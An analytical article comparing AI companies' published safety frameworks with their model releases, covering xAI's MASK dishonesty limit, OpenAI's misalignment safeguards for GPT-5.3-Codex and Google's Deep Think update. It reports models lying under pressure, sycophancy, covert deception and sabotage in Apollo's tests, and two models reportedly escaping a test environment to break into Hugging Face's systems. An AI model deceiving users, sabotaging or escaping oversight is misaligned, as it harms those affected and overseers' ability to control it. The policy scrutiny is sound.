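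Both promises depend on the meaning of "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research. It rewrote that threshold in version 3.0 and revised it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Version 3.4 added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Each revision may be sensible, but each also changes when the company's remaining promises to delay apply.

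Anthropic's two records of changes still differ slightly. On its history page, Anthropic wrote that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. In version 2.1, the company also promised to publish a new version before any changes took effect, whereas under version 3.4 it may publish on the day they take effect. Greenblatt had complained that outsiders had too little time to respond.

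The July 2026 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which its reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, Axios reported. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents. Several of the reviewers are prominent researchers who worry about advanced AI, so the grades reflect a demanding view of safety, but readers can check the finding about commitments against the companies' policies.

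Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their standards. The Index does not show that this happened. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise, OpenAI had already made its requirements depend on its rivals' behaviour.

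## Model releases compared with the companies' own policies

In three of the Watchtower entries that Gallagher links to, a company released a model that appeared to break a policy it had already published. Such breaches would be fairly simple to establish if companies stated how much risk they accept, but they rarely do. Stelling and colleagues scored every company in their December 2025 study below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below some figure, critics could ask for its estimate and dispute it. Without such a figure, they can only argue about the wording of the company's safeguards, such as when a clause applies or what counts as an update. Of the three cases, only xAI's involves a number that readers can compare with a test result.

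### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher notes that the fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

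MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once in a setting that encourages a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that tells the tourist yes but answers no to the neutral question has lied. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which a model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% is not necessarily honest the other 51% of the time.

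About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for coding agents. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI had tested the final version before release, so it already knew the result.

xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer any question without clear criminal intent. It also judged the overall risk to be low, partly because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses. It did not mention the 50% limit anywhere in the card.

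The limit applied to "system deployment", with no exception for coding models. Earlier in the same card, xAI had explained that it ran most of its usual chat tests because customers could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with an agent, which can act on its own, than with a chatbot. In xAI's favour, it ran MASK without the software that turns the model into a coding agent, so the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves while coding. But that is a reason to choose a better test, and xAI had chosen MASK only days earlier.

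xAI could have based a better defence on a clause at the end of its framework, which allowed that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. For example, xAI might give a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted parties if this helped defenders more than attackers. xAI did not invoke this clause for Grok Code Fast 1, and a clause that broad could excuse almost any result. A lawyer might still argue that it permitted the release, but the documents establish that xAI released a model that failed the company's own test, and that xAI did not acknowledge the failure.

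The Midas Project lists this case on Watchtower, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the breach. The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, and quoted Stein-Perlman as saying that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the 71.9% figure itself, so "quietly" is accurate only in that the company did not mention the limit.

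AI Lab Watch criticized the limit itself in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of an AI system that pursues catastrophic goals of its own. xAI had not replied a week after the critique first appeared. If the critique is right, a score below 50% would also have been little evidence that the model was safe. The breach is better evidence of how seriously xAI took its promise than of how dangerous the model was.

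The next model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came much closer to compliance. Gallagher writes that it had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but 49% was almost certainly its dishonesty rate. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives the model's deception rate as 0.49, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. The version that answers without extended reasoning scored 0.46. Grok 4.1 Thinking therefore passed by about one percentage point. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that the company measured the model's behaviour in line with its framework.

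Grok 4.1 was also more sycophantic than Grok 4, meaning that it more often agreed with users who were wrong. According to The Decoder, the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning and 0.23 without it. xAI had listed sycophancy as a concern in its framework but had set no limit on it, so the increase did not violate the framework.

xAI kept the MASK limit, word for word, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and dated 30 December. From January 2026, a release like Grok Code Fast 1 could therefore have exposed it to a penalty. Six months later the limit was gone. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, does not mention MASK and contains no numerical threshold. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable",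 after weighing all the evidence and allowing a safety margin whose size it does not give.

The new framework is stronger in some respects. For example, it covers harmful manipulation, and xAI's security goal now includes state-sponsored attackers, whereas in 2025 the company claimed only to protect its models against theft by non-state groups. xAI no longer commits to a particular score on the MASK honesty test, but it still runs the test and publishes the results. The changelog in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrected MASK results.

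### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

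The framework requires OpenAI to protect a model rated High in cybersecurity against theft and against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" if OpenAI deploys the model on a large scale inside the company. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that works against its developers, for instance by sabotaging their research or disabling the systems that monitor it.

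The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI had already said in a note in the system card that its own wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

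OpenAI's framework lists its thresholds in a table with separate columns for the capability, the associated risk and the required safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model with both abilities could get around its monitoring. The safeguards column, which sets out the requirement, calls for protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy.

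OpenAI's reading is still more plausible than this suggests. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI tells staff to start with how harm could plausibly occur and then choose safeguards to match. If only an autonomous model could cause the harm in question, the safeguards would have little purpose for any other model. A second table lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High, which could mean that both conditions must hold.

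An appendix to the framework, however, suggests that the requirement also applies to models that lack autonomous capability. In it, OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that it has controlled the risk from a misaligned model, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI would not need to list that claim if the requirement did not apply to such models. On this reading, which seems the more natural one, OpenAI could still have used the model widely inside the company, but it first had to show that the model could not act autonomously.

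OpenAI would have struggled to do so, because the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy and the company had no robust ones. It admitted this in the system card and said it relied on proxies. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for the report the framework requires. A spokesperson told Fortune that the proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this.

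The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model could not solve any challenge in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove a lack of autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

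OpenAI also found little sign that the model was inclined to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a low but non-zero rate of covert deception. The model did very well when Apollo instructed it to sabotage another AI system, but these were short tasks in a controlled setting, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from realistic monitoring.

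The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's reading, the company could skip the safeguards because it had no good evidence of autonomy, while under the Midas Project's, it needed good evidence that autonomy was absent. OpenAI had applied the stricter standard to hacking, where it assumed the worst because it could not rule it out. It did not explain why autonomy, which it was even less able to measure, did not require the same caution.

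Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. Less partisan evidence comes from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, when AI Lab Watch had no release to criticise. Its summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, which is also the Midas Project's interpretation.

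On balance, the documents support the Midas Project's reading of what the framework required. The evidence of a breach is weaker than in xAI's case, partly because public release alone would not trigger the clause, which covers large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI did not state in the card how widely its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by openly adding the missing condition to its framework before the release. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

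It is up to California to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and the available reporting mentions no public decision. In February, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, which mentioned no enforcement action. The July article also called the Preparedness Framework voluntary, whereas the February article had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California.

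The July article concerned a more serious incident, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnston and other critics thought this met the framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed, but promised a technical report. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold was vague, since it refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws exploited in this attack might not have been severe enough. But the models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly repeat its February argument about autonomy.

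### Google's update to Deep Think

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

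The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

The first answer settles little, because Google's promise covers updates, and an update can make a system far more capable even if the underlying model stays the same. The size of the jump is harder to interpret because Gallagher compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, not with the previous Deep Think, so some of the difference may come from the mode itself. A high ARC-AGI-2 score is a reason to run safety evaluations, but it does not suggest that the model would fail them, because the benchmark does not test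 for dangerous skills.

If the second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise, because the text Gallagher quotes commits the company to running evaluations but not to publishing the results before release. Outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that Google ran additional evaluations. The two answers are compatible, since Google could have considered the old evaluations sufficient and still run more, but it is odd that the spokesperson mentioned the additional work only after a second question.

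A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that Google gave users an unannounced model for seven days while citing its predecessor's evaluations. The timing and the jump in performance make this plausible, and Gallagher writes cautiously that users "appear to have had access" to such a model. But Google's spokesperson had said the opposite, and a company can improve a reasoning mode by giving the same model more computing time or better instructions. Google's internal records would show which model handled users' requests that week and when the company ran the additional evaluations, but Gallagher's account includes neither fact.
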